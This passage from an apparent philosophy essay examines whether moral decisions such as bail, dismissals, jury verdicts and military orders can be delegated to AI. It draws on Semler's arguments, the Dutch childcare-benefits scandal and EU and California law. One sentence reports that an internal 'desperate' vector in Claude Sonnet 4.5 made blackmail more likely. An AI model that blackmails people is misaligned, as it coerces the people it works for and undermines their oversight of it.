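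Semler could say that a functional alarm would do just as well. A program could count the families whose repayments exceed their income, and refer the rule to a manager if there were too many. This would work for any harm its designers had thought of. The man's distress can also alert him to harms nobody listed, which is a large practical advantage over a simple program. But a more capable system might learn to notice those harms too, and it isn't obvious that it would need to feel distress to do so.

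### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, something close to the mother's case happened to tens of thousands of families. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters when they claimed childcare benefits, and often ordered them to repay tens of thousands of euros. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

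The software did only part of the damage in this case, though people often describe it as a disaster caused by an algorithm. From 2013, a program gave applications a risk score and selected the highest-scoring ones for officials to check. It was trained on earlier cases, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who received a flagged application weren't told why the program had flagged it.

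The program didn't decide how much anyone owed. Officials stopped families' payments before they had finished investigating, and treated suspicions about one childminding agency as grounds to suspect all the parents who used it. They also refused reasonable repayment plans to parents they had labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. The harshest part was how the authority and the courts read the law, which required parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs to repay the whole amount. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, when it decided that the authority could consider the consequences for parents.

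The scandal shows how badly a system can go wrong when no part of it can detect cruelty. A risk score is the same whether the error behind it is a forged invoice or a forgotten signature, and the program could not detect what happened to the families it picked out. But people with feelings were involved at every later stage, and some of them spoke to desperate parents and carried on. They may have believed that the parents were cheats or that the law left them no choice.

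In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her managers didn't follow her advice. Whatever she felt about the families, her memo made a legal argument, and an agent without feelings could have made the same one. The parents needed somebody who noticed the harm and had the power to stop it.

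The program was also prejudiced without being hostile. If officials have spent years looking for fraud mainly among foreign applicants, they will have found more of it there, and a program trained on their files may rate foreigners as riskier.

This kind of bias is harder to remove than a bad mood. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described how the city of Amsterdam had tried to build a fair program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The first version was more likely to flag migrants wrongly. The city adjusted the training data to correct this, but when it tried the program on real applications, the program wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers, and Amsterdam abandoned it.

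### Lack of feeling or consistency

Arkin's robots and Kleinberg's bail program have no felt emotions, as far as anyone knows, but this may not be why they would do better than people. Bad moods and fear do harm through their effect on decisions, and a zombie, which feels nothing but behaves exactly like a human, would make the same decisions. A zombie judge would hand out the same extra 32 days after an upset loss, and a zombie soldier would shoot the father at the checkpoint just as readily as a frightened human would.

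So even if designers knew that a system had no feelings, they would still have to make sure that nothing in it distorted its decisions as a bad mood can distort a person's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" vector, for example, made blackmail more likely whether or not the model felt anything.

Much of the gain in the courts seems to come from consistency. Kleinberg and his colleagues also built a program that predicted what the judges would usually do with a given kind of defendant. Following its predictions would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. The program had learned its approach from the judges, including many of their mistakes, but it applied that approach consistently. Whatever made the judges depart from it, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, apparently did more harm than good on average.

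People can become more consistent without giving up their feelings. A judge can write down a range of sentences for an offence before she meets the offender, and explain her reasons if she goes outside it. She can ask a colleague to review the sentences she gave in the week after a bad defeat. These steps would not make her as consistent as a program, and they would take time that a crowded court may not have. But she could still feel that a sentence inside the range was wrong. Consistency alone would not protect people from a bad rule, since the Dutch authority could have applied its repayment rule to every parent with perfect consistency.

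The checkpoint is a harder case, because a soldier can't make himself indifferent to his own death by following a procedure, and training could give him only part of the robot's advantage. But the robot has that advantage because it doesn't have to protect itself, and an army could give a soldier some of it by letting him watch the road from behind thick armour. He would have more time to find out who was in the car, and he could still be horrified at the thought of killing the father.

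## The case against delegating moral decisions to systems that are not moral agents

People who want software to decide about bail, or robots to guard checkpoints, usually argue that this would lead to better decisions. Semler's main argument against delegation could succeed even if they are right. In her thesis, she imagines an AI system that makes moral decisions exactly as well as a person would, and argues that it can still be wrong to leave a decision to the system, because it isn't a moral agent.

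### Camilla's three options

Camilla, an executive at a company that is cutting costs, has to dismiss one of two employees. They have different strengths and weaknesses. There is a right choice, because the reasons for dismissing one of them are stronger, but Camilla doesn't have time to find it. Company policy allows her to delegate the decision. She can flip a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use the company's AI system, which has access to the personnel files and can explain its choice in ordinary language.

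Semler says that flipping a coin would be wrong because a coin is unreliable and isn't a moral agent, though it might be acceptable if both employees had equally good claims to stay. Asking the assistant is fine because he has a good record with such decisions and is a moral agent. Semler stipulates that the AI system is as reliable as the assistant, gives equally good reasons, and would pick the same person, who is also the one Camilla would have picked herself. The remaining difference is that the system isn't a moral agent.

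Many people will feel that Camilla should ask the assistant, but that might show only that he is the better option. Semler makes the stronger claim that it would be wrong for her to use the system. The assistant's choice is an action because it comes from his beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler thinks that current systems have no such states, so the system's producing a name is mere behaviour, like a coin landing heads. If Camilla uses the system, she replaces an action with behaviour, and Semler thinks that some decisions ought to be moral actions.

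Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would object that AI systems do more than behave. They argue that an autonomous weapon is very different from a bullet, because a bullet doesn't choose its target. Semler answers that a hurricane is much more complex than a gust of wind but still isn't an agent. She adds that imitating an action isn't enough, since an actor who plays a murderer hasn't killed anyone. These replies are less convincing for the newest systems, some of which seem to pursue goals, but Semler's argument doesn't depend on them. A dog acts on purpose, but Camilla would still be wrong to let a dog choose, because it can't act for moral reasons. So even if some AI systems are agents, Semler's argument applies to them as long as they aren't moral agents.

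### Harming and wronging

To wrong someone is to fail in a duty one owes them, often by violating their rights, and Semler thinks only moral agents can do that. A robot vacuum cleaner that knocks over a child has harmed her without wronging her, because it owed her nothing. It has done something wrong in a loose sense, in that it has malfunctioned or has done what would be wrong if a person did it.

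It matters whether a person or the wind causes an injury. A man who breaks his arm when an angry passer-by pushes him can demand an apology, compensation and an admission that he didn't deserve it. He could make none of these demands if the wind had knocked him over. Semler calls them a "moral toolkit", which people have only when someone has wronged them.

Suppose one of Camilla's two employees, Fabiana, loses her job and thinks the other should have gone instead. If the assistant made the choice, she can accuse him of treating her unfairly. If the AI system made it, Semler thinks the choice seriously harmed Fabiana but wronged nobody. Someone at the company may well be willing to listen to her, but on Semler's view she has nothing to complain about.

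The philosopher Linda Eggert raises a similar problem about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. If a machine has no duties, then being run over by one seems to be just bad luck, morally no different from being struck by lightning or bitten by a shark. Eggert finds this unacceptable because pedestrians have a right not to be run over, and they shouldn't lose that protection just because a car drives itself.

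Eggert considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is Judith Thomson's view that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent, but Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't violate anyone's rights. The second is to build a weapon that behaves as though it knew that civilians have a right to live, but Eggert replies that complying with a duty involves knowing that one has it. She leaves the problem open, while Semler concludes that it can be wrong to use such machines at all when important rights are at stake.

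### Whether it is better to be harmed without being wronged

Marcel might well prefer that the wind had broken his arm rather than the passer-by, since he would have the same injury without the experience of being attacked. Fabiana might likewise be glad that no person had treated her unfairly. If being wronged is bad, it seems odd to object to a machine because it can't wrong anyone.

Semler replies by comparing Fabiana's dismissal with a bankruptcy. If the company fails and everyone loses their job, nobody has been wronged, because the company has still respected everyone's rights. But when the company has to choose between two people, Fabiana has a right to a fair choice. The AI system can't violate that right, but Semler thinks that it can't respect it either, and that a right is useless if nothing could violate it. She adds that someone who never made promises would never break one,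 but their friends would lose something valuable, because promises are worth having even though people sometimes break them.

However, a machine can sometimes give people what they have a right to. Suppose a man promises to water his neighbour's tomatoes while she is away, and sets up a sprinkler on a timer. If the tomatoes get enough water, he has kept his promise, even though the sprinkler did the watering. If the timer breaks, his neighbour can complain to him about her dead tomatoes, not just about his decision to use a timer. So Semler can't assume without argument that mere behaviour can't satisfy a right.

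She could answer that the company owes Fabiana fair consideration of her claim to stay as well as the correct result, and that only a moral agent can consider a claim. Susienka argues similarly in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that judges, doctors and others with similar duties owe people "recognition respect", the respect due to someone simply as a human moral agent. When a judge sends a woman to prison, somebody has to endorse that sentence for her in particular, knowing what it will mean for her life. A judge who merely reads out a system's result hasn't done this, even if every expert would agree with it.

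Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them. This objection is less persuasive, because the assistant relies on generalisations too, such as that someone who has missed several deadlines will probably miss more. Her point about endorsement is better, but it applies to letting a system settle the matter, not to consulting one. If Camilla read the system's recommendation, thought about Fabiana's circumstances and made up her own mind, she would give Fabiana the consideration she is owed.

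Francis and Karhu (2023) argue in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a human to do. Eggert finds this kind of possibility troubling. In the footbridge dilemma, most people refuse to push one man to his death to save five. If pushing him is wrong partly because of what it shows about the person who does it, a robot that pushed him might not be doing anything wrong, and it is unclear whether it would therefore be permissible to put a robot on the bridge to push him. Semler would say that something is lost even if four more people survive, because nobody has treated the man's life as something they must answer for. But she would still have to explain why that loss is serious enough to forbid using the robot.

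### Whether Camilla wrongs Fabiana by delegating

Fabiana may not need a complaint against the AI system if she has one against Camilla, who decided to use it. Semler accepts that Camilla is responsible for delegating the decision, but thinks this is a different wrong from the one Fabiana is complaining about. Fabiana's grievance is that the company dismissed her when it should have dismissed her colleague, and she can only fault Camilla for using the system. Semler thinks it wouldn't help to hold the system's developers responsible as well, because however many people shared the responsibility, none of them would have made the mistaken choice between the two employees.

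This reply leaves out how the dismissal happens. The system produces a name, and then Camilla, or someone else acting for the company, ends Fabiana's employment. Fabiana can complain directly about that action, on the grounds that the company dismissed her without a good enough reason.

We can compare her with an innocent man whom a court convicts because of a faulty laboratory test. The test is normally very reliable, and nobody could have noticed the fault. When the truth comes out, he will complain not only that the court relied on the test, but that the state locked up an innocent man. Nobody would tell him that he had merely been unlucky, and most people would think the state owed him an apology and compensation.

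Semler could correctly point out that no one in this example judged Fabiana unfairly, as an assistant who dismissed her out of spite would have. She therefore loses one possible complaint when the company uses the AI system. But she keeps most of her moral recourse, because she can still demand an explanation from the company, ask it to admit the mistake, and insist on compensation or her old job. Semler's argument is therefore more convincing when the people in charge refuse to answer for what the system chose. That refusal would be a serious wrong, but a company could avoid it without giving up the system.

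### Moral shrinking and deskilling

Semler also thinks delegation is bad for the people who delegate. She imagines a world in which AI systems are so accurate that people leave all their moral decisions to them. People still set up the systems, but do little else that counts as a moral action. Semler calls this "moral shrinking" and thinks such a world would be worse than ours, even though its decisions would be very good.

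Her reason is that moral action is valuable in itself. Someone who avoids all relationships will never have her heart broken but will miss an important part of life, and Semler thinks the same is true of someone who avoids moral decisions so as never to wrong anybody. She doesn't claim that more moral action is always better, just as a person who makes 101 promises isn't better off than one who makes 100. It also matters which decisions people give up. Deciding to use the AI system is still a moral decision, but a much easier one than deciding whom to dismiss.

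Some decisions can't be delegated. A woman who asks an assistant, whether human or AI, to choose her partner's birthday present has missed the point of giving one. Semler thinks that only a few decisions are like this, and that organisations can reduce the number further. A company might forbid executives to delegate certain choices, for example, but it could change that rule. In the worst cases of delegation, people use a complicated system to distance themselves from a decision and then claim that they weren't responsible for it, which some writers call "agency laundering".

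Delegation may also lead to "moral deskilling", in which people who no longer make hard moral decisions become worse at them. They would then be badly prepared when a system failed or a friend asked for advice. Semler adds that one way people connect is by dealing with one another over moral matters, so handing these matters to machines may leave people more isolated.

These arguments don't show that Camilla should choose the assistant over the AI system, at least for her own sake. She misses the chance to make the decision and gets no practice whichever she uses. Semler acknowledges that her points may count against delegating moral decisions in general. The assistant would get practice, though, so a company that used its AI system for every dismissal might end up with no managers who could judge one fairly. But using it once would hardly affect anybody's skills.

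*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI system in the decision. Those who involved it transferred significantly less. Participants with a more generous outlook were more likely to involve the AI, so the difference doesn't seem to come from selfish people choosing to use it. Those who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it. This looks more like agency laundering than deskilling, because the participants may have known what a fair transfer would be and used the system to feel less bad about keeping the money.

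### When delegation is acceptable

Semler thinks delegating a moral decision to an AI system is acceptable when little is at stake for anyone it might harm, and when it doesn't greatly reduce the part that moral decisions play in the delegator's life. For example, a calendar program that rearranges meetings may put one colleague's convenience before another's. That is a minor moral matter, and nobody does wrong by using the program.

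People can also give up their claim to have a moral agent decide. Fabiana might not mind who or what makes the choice, as long as she is compensated if it is mistaken. Semler insists that this is Fabiana's decision, not Camilla's. Susienka would also let people have AI judges if they wanted them, and mentions people who have suffered biased treatment in a country with a history of applying the law unequally.

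But waivers are hard to use in a workplace. An employee who is afraid of losing her job may agree to anything her employer suggests. The two people whose jobs are at risk may also disagree. If Fabiana is happy for the system to choose but her colleague wants a person to hear him out, the company can't grant both wishes with a single decision.

Semler's last exception comes from John Danaher's work on "tragic choices", in which important moral considerations conflict and whatever a person does leaves a moral stain. For example, a coastguard officer with one lifeboat and two sinking ferries, each carrying 40 people, can't save both and may never forgive himself for abandoning one. Semler suggests that in rare cases like this it might be better to let an AI system choose, even though the stakes are so high.

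This exception fits awkwardly with the rest of her argument. If the officer's reasons are balanced, there is no right answer for the system to find, and he could flip a coin instead. The exception also protects the officer's peace of mind in a way that may hurt the families of those who drown, who may want to know that somebody struggled over the decision. If Semler lets his peace of mind count against their claims, she needs to explain why a manager who can't sleep after dismissing people shouldn't also hand the job to a machine.

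### Forty more mistaken dismissals

Semler makes the assistant and the AI system equally accurate to isolate what moral agency adds. In practice, employers may find that one is more accurate than the other. Suppose a large company has to make 1,000 choices like Camilla's, and that its assistant managers would dismiss the wrong person in 100 of them, while the system would do so in 60. To rule out the system in this hypothetical case, Semler's argument would have to justify dismissing the wrong person 40 more times.

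One employee has to go in each case, so 1,000 people lose their jobs whether the assistants or the system decides. But the assistants would dismiss 40 more people with the better claim to stay than the system would. Semler suggests that employees may have a right not to lose their jobs unjustly. These 40 would lose theirs without good reason, so anyone who cares about that right has a reason to prefer the system.

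The system's 60 mistakes might not all be among the assistants' 100. If they had 20 mistakes in common, the system would save 80 people whom the assistants would have wrongly dismissed, but it would wrongly dismiss 40 whom the assistants would have kept. Eggert notes that self-driving cars could similarly kill fewer people overall but kill some who would otherwise have lived. Each of the 40 could truthfully say that a person would have got it right. But if the company used the assistants, 80 people could truthfully say that the system would have got it right, so this complaint can't justify preferring the assistants.

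The assistants' victims might be better placed to seek a remedy. But an assistant who weighed the evidence carefully and made an honest mistake may not have wronged anyone, so not all 100 could accuse him of treating them unfairly. The company could also compensate the system's victims or give them their jobs back. Eggert points out that someone can owe compensation without being to blame, for instance because they benefited from what caused the harm. She thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm merely because the victims would have clearer grounds for redress. That seems right, since the extra harm here is 40 more people losing their jobs.

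The value of moral action to the managers doesn't seem to justify the extra mistakes either. It would be hard to tell a man who had wrongly lost his job that making the decision had enriched his manager's moral life. Deskilling is a better reason to have managers decide, because managers who had lost the habit of judging dismissals might not notice if the system's mistakes rose from 60 to 200 after the company reorganised. However, the company could guard against this by having managers decide a sample of the 1,000 cases rather than all of them.

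Semler's best answer would be that everyone gains something when a moral agent decides. If each employee has a right to have someone consider her claim, the assistants respect that right in the 900 cases they get right, and in many of the others too. The company would then have to weigh this benefit to many people against 40 unjust dismissals. One way to do this is to ask what employees would choose in advance. An employee with the better claim to stay would have a 10 percent chance of losing her job if an assistant decided, and a 6 percent chance if the system did. Some people might accept the extra risk to have a person decide, but someone with a mortgage and two children might not. If nearly all the employees freely preferred the assistants, this could justify the 40 extra mistakes. Semler already lets people waive their claim to a human decision, so she could hardly object to considering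 their preferences here.

Semler says that people shouldn't delegate decisions when much is at stake for the potential victims, and gives autonomous weapons as an example of something societies could reasonably prohibit. But high stakes also make mistakes worse, so they don't settle the matter in her favour. If the 40 extra mistakes were civilian deaths, Arkin could cite them as a reason to use the machine. Semler assumes equal accuracy, so her argument doesn't establish how many mistakes are too many. It gives a reason against delegating, but a large enough difference in accuracy could outweigh it.

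Before relying on such a difference, though, the company would need to know what its figures measured. Susienka gives the example of a bank whose lending software is designed to avoid risky borrowers, and so turns away some people who would have repaid their loans. The software may do exactly what the bank wants without judging people accurately. Similarly, if the company counted a dismissal as correct whenever it kept the more profitable employee, the 60 mistakes wouldn't include people who lost their jobs because they took time off for cancer treatment. Somebody has to make a moral judgment about which dismissals are mistaken before anyone can count them.

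The company might try to combine the two by having the assistants check the system's choices. Whether this reduced the number of mistakes would depend on how often they were right to overrule it. If they overruled it in 50 cases and were right in 30, mistakes would fall from 60 to 50. If they were right in only 15, mistakes would rise to 80. If they never overruled it, there would still be 60 mistakes, but the system would effectively be making every decision. Susienka doubts that people in this position would overrule a system often, because they would be under pressure to conform and checking its work takes time the system was supposed to save. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

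### What the law asks of the human

Lawmakers have also tried to keep people involved in decisions like Camilla's, though their reasons differ from Semler's.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a dismissal clearly does. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, the employee can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

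The consent exception resembles Semler's waiver. The regulation as a whole aims to protect people's fundamental rights, especially over their personal data, though the article doesn't state its own purpose. The preamble's discussion of automated decisions covers fairness, transparency, reducing errors and preventing discrimination. So accuracy is part of the purpose, and the right to contest a decision also makes the employer answer for it.

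Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers how companies design high-risk AI systems, including those used to decide whom to dismiss. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its results, and override or stop it. This oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, a purpose that is wider than accuracy but still about preventing harm. Article 14 doesn't require a person to make each decision. If Camilla understood the system, could overrule it and chose not to, her company could comply with the article even though the system had picked Fabiana.

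Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

California's law is the closest to Camilla's case. The governor approved it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a human has to corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files, work samples or interviews with witnesses. The employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the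 employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision. It must give her the contact details of a person who can tell her more.

The law does not state its purpose. A press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says that the law requires human oversight of workplace AI "to prevent abuses" (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). The California State Assembly describes the bill as a narrower version of one that the governor had vetoed. The law's requirements suggest two more specific aims, which are to catch the system's errors through corroboration and to help employees hold employers to account through written notice.

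The state's enforcement of this law closely parallels Semler's distinction between dismissing the wrong person and delegating the choice. An employer faces a civil penalty of $500 for each violation, and it can violate the rule by relying solely on a system even if it dismissed the right person. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have let employees sue for damages themselves, but the final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Employees keep any rights that other laws give them against unfair dismissal.

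The law also treats waivers more cautiously than Semler does. The only waiver it mentions is in a collective bargaining agreement, which must explicitly waive the law's protections and protect workers from algorithmic management in some other way. A union negotiates the agreement, which avoids the problem of a frightened employee signing whatever her manager gives her. But Fabiana's union could also waive the protection when she wanted to keep it.

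None of these rules requires a moral agent to weigh Fabiana's claim to keep her job. California's rule comes closest, but its reviewer only has to corroborate the decision, and may do so with the same data the system used. Suppose the system picked Fabiana because her sales had fallen. A reviewer could confirm the sales figures and approve her dismissal without asking whether it was fair to count the months when she was nursing her father.

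## Which decisions call for someone who can feel

The AI system that Camilla could have used to choose whom to dismiss wasn't a moral agent, and most of Semler's objections to it depend on that. An artificial moral agent could weigh an employee's claim to keep her job, treat her unfairly and be to blame for it. But it would still feel nothing, and Semler thinks this is a reason to keep it out of some roles, even if it decided as well as a good human would.

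### Indifference and its revision

Semler argues against the view, which she calls Indifference, that people choosing who should make a moral decision never have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one. Her first version of the principle compared humans with artificial agents, so rejecting it could look like speciesism, a preference for humans merely because they are human. The newer wording makes it clearer that she objects to an agent's lack of experience and doesn't think it matters whether the agent is made of carbon or aluminium.

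Semler starts with two cases. Mel's car has broken down, and she asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because she has a sick cat at home. The mechanic has to weigh this against the other customers' needs, which is a small moral decision. Eleanor is a soldier on the front line, and her commander has to decide whether to send her on an operation that may kill her. Semler stipulates that the human and artificial candidates for each job are equally good at the work and at moral reasoning. She thinks it matters whether Eleanor's commander is human or artificial, but not whether Mel's mechanic is.

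Semler therefore revises the principle to say that people should be indifferent when moral agency is all that matters. Taken strictly, this would hardly ever apply. Semler admits that even at the garage, talking to the mechanic might be Mel's only contact with another person that day, but she thinks this is too slight a reason to insist on a human mechanic. Under the revised principle, then, the reason to prefer a human gets stronger the more a role requires something besides moral agency.

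### Moral status and affect

Semler identifies two differences between humans and unfeeling artificial agents that could matter. The first, the moral status asymmetry, is that humans are moral patients and these agents are not. She assumes without argument that only conscious beings can be moral patients.

This difference has drastic consequences. Suppose a thief is running off with Mel's umbrella, and the artificial mechanic can stop him only by stepping in front of a lorry that will crush it. On Semler's view, it should do so unless this would burden other people too much, as it might if the garage owner couldn't afford a replacement. A human mechanic could refuse because her own life matters, but the artificial mechanic has no interests to weigh against Mel's. An employer also wouldn't wrong it by giving the job to a human instead.

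The second difference, the affective asymmetry, is that humans have felt emotions and the artificial agent has at most functional ones. The agent knows that Eleanor's death would devastate her parents, and it counts this as a reason not to send her. It lacks only the grief itself. Semler insists that this does not impair its moral agency, but she asks when a role calls for someone who could feel grief.

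### Trust without friendship

Any relationship between a human and an unfeeling agent would be unequal, since the agent would have obligations to the human and the human would have none to it. But people have unequal relationships too. A mother may take away her young son's phone, and he probably may not take hers, yet they still have a relationship. Semler replies that the inequality limits what kind of relationship they can have, because a mother and a small child can't relate to each other as two adults do.

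The affective asymmetry adds another limit. Semler thinks friends and romantic partners must have feelings for each other. She imagines a couple, Bert and Ernie, in which Bert acts lovingly but doesn't care about Ernie at all. When Ernie finds out, he should conclude that the relationship was never authentic.

The example doesn't quite isolate feeling, because Bert is also deceiving Ernie. And since Bert doesn't care what happens to Ernie, he may leave as soon as the pretence becomes a nuisance. An artificial agent could want Ernie to be well off, tell him on the first day that it feels nothing, and look after him for forty years. Ernie might still think that something was missing, but he couldn't accuse the agent of deceiving him.

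Mark Coeckelbergh goes further and suggests that behaviour may be enough. People never observe one another's feelings directly, so he thinks their relationships depend on how others appear to them. On his view, if an artificial agent behaved in every way like a caring friend, people should treat it as one. Semler replies that people can usually infer feelings from behaviour because they know that other humans are conscious, and that they can't make the same inference about an agent they know to be unconscious.

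Coeckelbergh could answer that relationships have only ever needed appearance, so he isn't using behaviour as evidence of anything further. He is probably right about how people react. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) draws on 36 studies and finds that human-like behaviour makes people more likely to see machines as moral agents. But on his view, a company could turn a product into a friend by giving it a warmer voice, which suggests that the view is flawed.

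Some users of Replika, an AI companion app, say they love their companions and describe close relationships with them, while knowing that they are talking to software. Semler accepts that their love is real and that the app may make them less lonely. She compares them to fans who love a celebrity, because in both cases the love is not returned.

An artificial moral agent would be a better companion than Replika in one respect, because a person could tell it a secret and trust it to think seriously about its duty before repeating it. Semler agrees that people could trust and rely on such an agent, and denies only that it could be their friend. But commanders, jurors and doctors don't have to be anyone's friend, so to exclude the agent from these roles, she has to show that they require more than trust.

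### Mechanics and commanders

Mel needs someone to fix her car and consider her request fairly. If the mechanic unjustly sends her to the back of the queue, she may deserve compensation, but she hardly needs the mechanic to feel guilty. Semler therefore thinks either a mechanic who can feel or one who can't will do.

Semler thinks Eleanor needs more from her commander. Soldiers in a unit have to trust and respect one another and feel that they are in it together, and an artificial commander couldn't share this feeling. She also expects a commander to feel the weight of sending someone into danger and to live with what follows. If an artificial commander recklessly sent Eleanor into battle without reinforcements, reprogramming it to do better next time wouldn't be enough, because a commander who did that ought at least to feel bad about it.

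An army could try to meet these needs separately. An artificial agent might choose who goes on the operation, while a human officer provides comradeship by eating with the soldiers, telling Eleanor that she is going and visiting her parents if she dies. But the officer would be grieving over a choice he hadn't made, and Eleanor may want whoever decides to risk her life to feel remorse for it. So the need for a commander who can feel remorse is a better reason to have a human decide than the need for comradeship, which another person in the unit could meet.

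Ruth's agent could repair some of the damage to her letters, but nobody can undo Eleanor's death, so Eleanor's parents have more reason to want the person who caused it to feel something. Semler's view is most plausible in cases like this.

### Jurors

Semler thinks people should always prefer human jurors to artificial ones, even though an artificial juror wouldn't dislike a defendant's face or feel sorry for him because he resembled a relative. Her reason is that defendants should face a jury of their peers. An artificial agent is a defendant's peer in one sense, since both can act for moral reasons. But it can't be wronged as he can, and it can't fully take part in blaming him or declining to blame him, because on her view blame is partly a matter of feeling.

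She also borrows an argument from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think that in a democracy some decisions should be role-reversible. The people who judge a defendant should live under the same rules as he does, so that any of them could one day be in his place. This matters even if someone outside the rules would reach the same verdict. A juror who sends a man to prison for hitting a burglar is also helping to decide what will happen to her if she ever hits one.

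A legislature could try to make artificial jurors subject to criminal law. But if nothing can be bad for an artificial juror, a prison sentence can't be either, and trading places with a defendant would be only a formality. So role reversibility depends mainly on moral status. A juror doesn't need to feel sympathy or indignation, as long as conviction would be bad for her too.

Semler accepts the view that corporations are already moral agents without feelings. She thinks the fact that nobody asks them to serve on juries supports her position. When people want to blame someone for what a company did, an executive often takes responsibility so that they can blame a person.

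But a jury is itself a group, and it can reach conclusions that none of its members holds, as the three directors did about the oil well. The jury as a whole feels nothing, so an unfeeling agent already seems to decide criminal cases. Semler answers that the requirement applies to the members. Nobody expects a jury, as a group, to feel guilty about convicting an innocent woman, but we might expect it of the twelve people who voted, any of whom could have been in her place. An artificial juror would have no conscious members.

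Semler's reason for preferring human jurors is weaker when only one of the twelve is artificial. If the verdict had to be unanimous, the artificial juror could block a conviction but couldn't secure one unless eleven people who might one day be defendants also agreed. The defendant would have much less to complain about than if all twelve jurors were artificial. Semler could still say that each juror has power over the defendant and so each should be his peer.

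### Doctors

Semler gives no single verdict on doctors. Doctors must decide how seriously to take a patient's complaints of pain, whether to try to change her mind when she refuses medicine, and how to share out scarce resources. An artificial moral agent could do all this and would understand consent. Semler finds it plausible that patients need nothing more for a single appointment or a screening.

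A patient who will see the same doctor for years may want one who feels the gravity of her illness, even if this makes no difference to the treatment. If the doctor fails her, she may also want to be angry at someone who can be hurt by it. Semler is open to letting patients' preferences decide some cases. A patient who values human contact might have reason to prefer a human even for a single blood test, while one who cares only about good judgment might be happy with an artificial doctor for decades.

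The choice between two patients who need the last intensive-care bed falls between these cases. The doctor may never have met either patient, so there may be no long relationship to protect. But one patient may die because of the choice, and his family may want whoever made it to feel how terrible it was. Semler's concern about relationships gives little reason to insist on a human here, but her concern about responsibility gives a fairly strong one. She says the answer depends on how strong both factors are but doesn't offer a way to measure them.

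Semler thinks her reasons also apply to existing AI systems, on top of the objection that they aren't moral agents. She recommends that developers not try to build AI jurors or military commanders, but allows that they might try to build AI mechanics and, for some purposes, AI doctors.

### A reason, a requirement and a right

A patient can have a reason to prefer a human doctor without having a right to one. For example, she may have an excellent reason to prefer a surgeon who speaks her first language, but if the only surgeon on duty doesn't speak it, the hospital doesn't wrong her by letting him operate. A right to a human decision would give her a claim against the hospital that administrators couldn't set aside just because an artificial doctor was cheaper.

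Semler says that defenders of such a right have struggled to justify it, and she leaves open whether her own argument could. She seems more ambitious in her 2025 abstract, where she writes of "grounds for requiring certain decisions to be made by human moral agents". But a requirement doesn't have to rest on anyone's right. A court can require judges to wear robes even though no defendant has a right to a robed judge. Similarly, a state might require human jurors because the public has an interest in citizens judging one another.

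Semler's reasons would justify requiring a human, though, only if they outweighed what people lose by the requirement. Her examples assume that a human is available and just as good. If a town couldn't find enough jurors and defendants waited in jail for a year, the case for insisting on twelve humans would be weaker than those examples suggest.

In an interview about AI and morality, Semler discusses bail with Byford and gives another reason to want a human to make the decision. She says that even if engineers removed all the bias from a system that predicts reoffending, people would still want the person deciding to recognise the defendant as a person. Susienka's point about recognition respect was similar. Both points are weaker as objections to an artificial moral agent, which would know that the defendant has a life of his own and would take his claims seriously. If recognition requires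 more than that, Semler has to explain what feeling adds.

### A juror with blunted emotions

If blaming a defendant properly requires feeling, then some humans seem to be poor jurors too. Suppose a juror has felt very little for other people since a brain injury. She listens carefully and judges the evidence well, but feels neither pity for the defendant nor indignation at what he did. The part of Semler's argument about affect also appears to count against her.

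Role reversibility gives no reason to replace a juror who can't feel indignation, since she is a moral patient, lives under the same law, and would find prison awful. Semler's principle doesn't support replacing her either, because it compares conscious agents with non-conscious ones, and she is still conscious. But then why does the principle draw the line at consciousness? If jurors must be able to feel indignation, the ability to feel pain shouldn't be enough to qualify her.

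Semler's better reply is that excluding the woman would wrong her, because it would treat her as less than a full citizen on account of an injury. On Semler's view, nobody can wrong an unfeeling agent by excluding it. Semler could therefore accept that there is some reason to prefer a juror with ordinary emotions, but say that the woman's claim to equal treatment outweighs it. Either juror would feel nothing for the defendant, so if that is acceptable in the woman's case, the juror's feelings can't matter much to him. The argument for human jurors should therefore rest on their moral status instead.

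Commanders are different, because nobody has a right to command. Semler's argument gives an army some reason not to promote an officer who feels nothing when his soldiers die. Many soldiers would probably agree, although they might change their minds if he had the army's best record of keeping soldiers alive.

### If the agent has moral status or feelings

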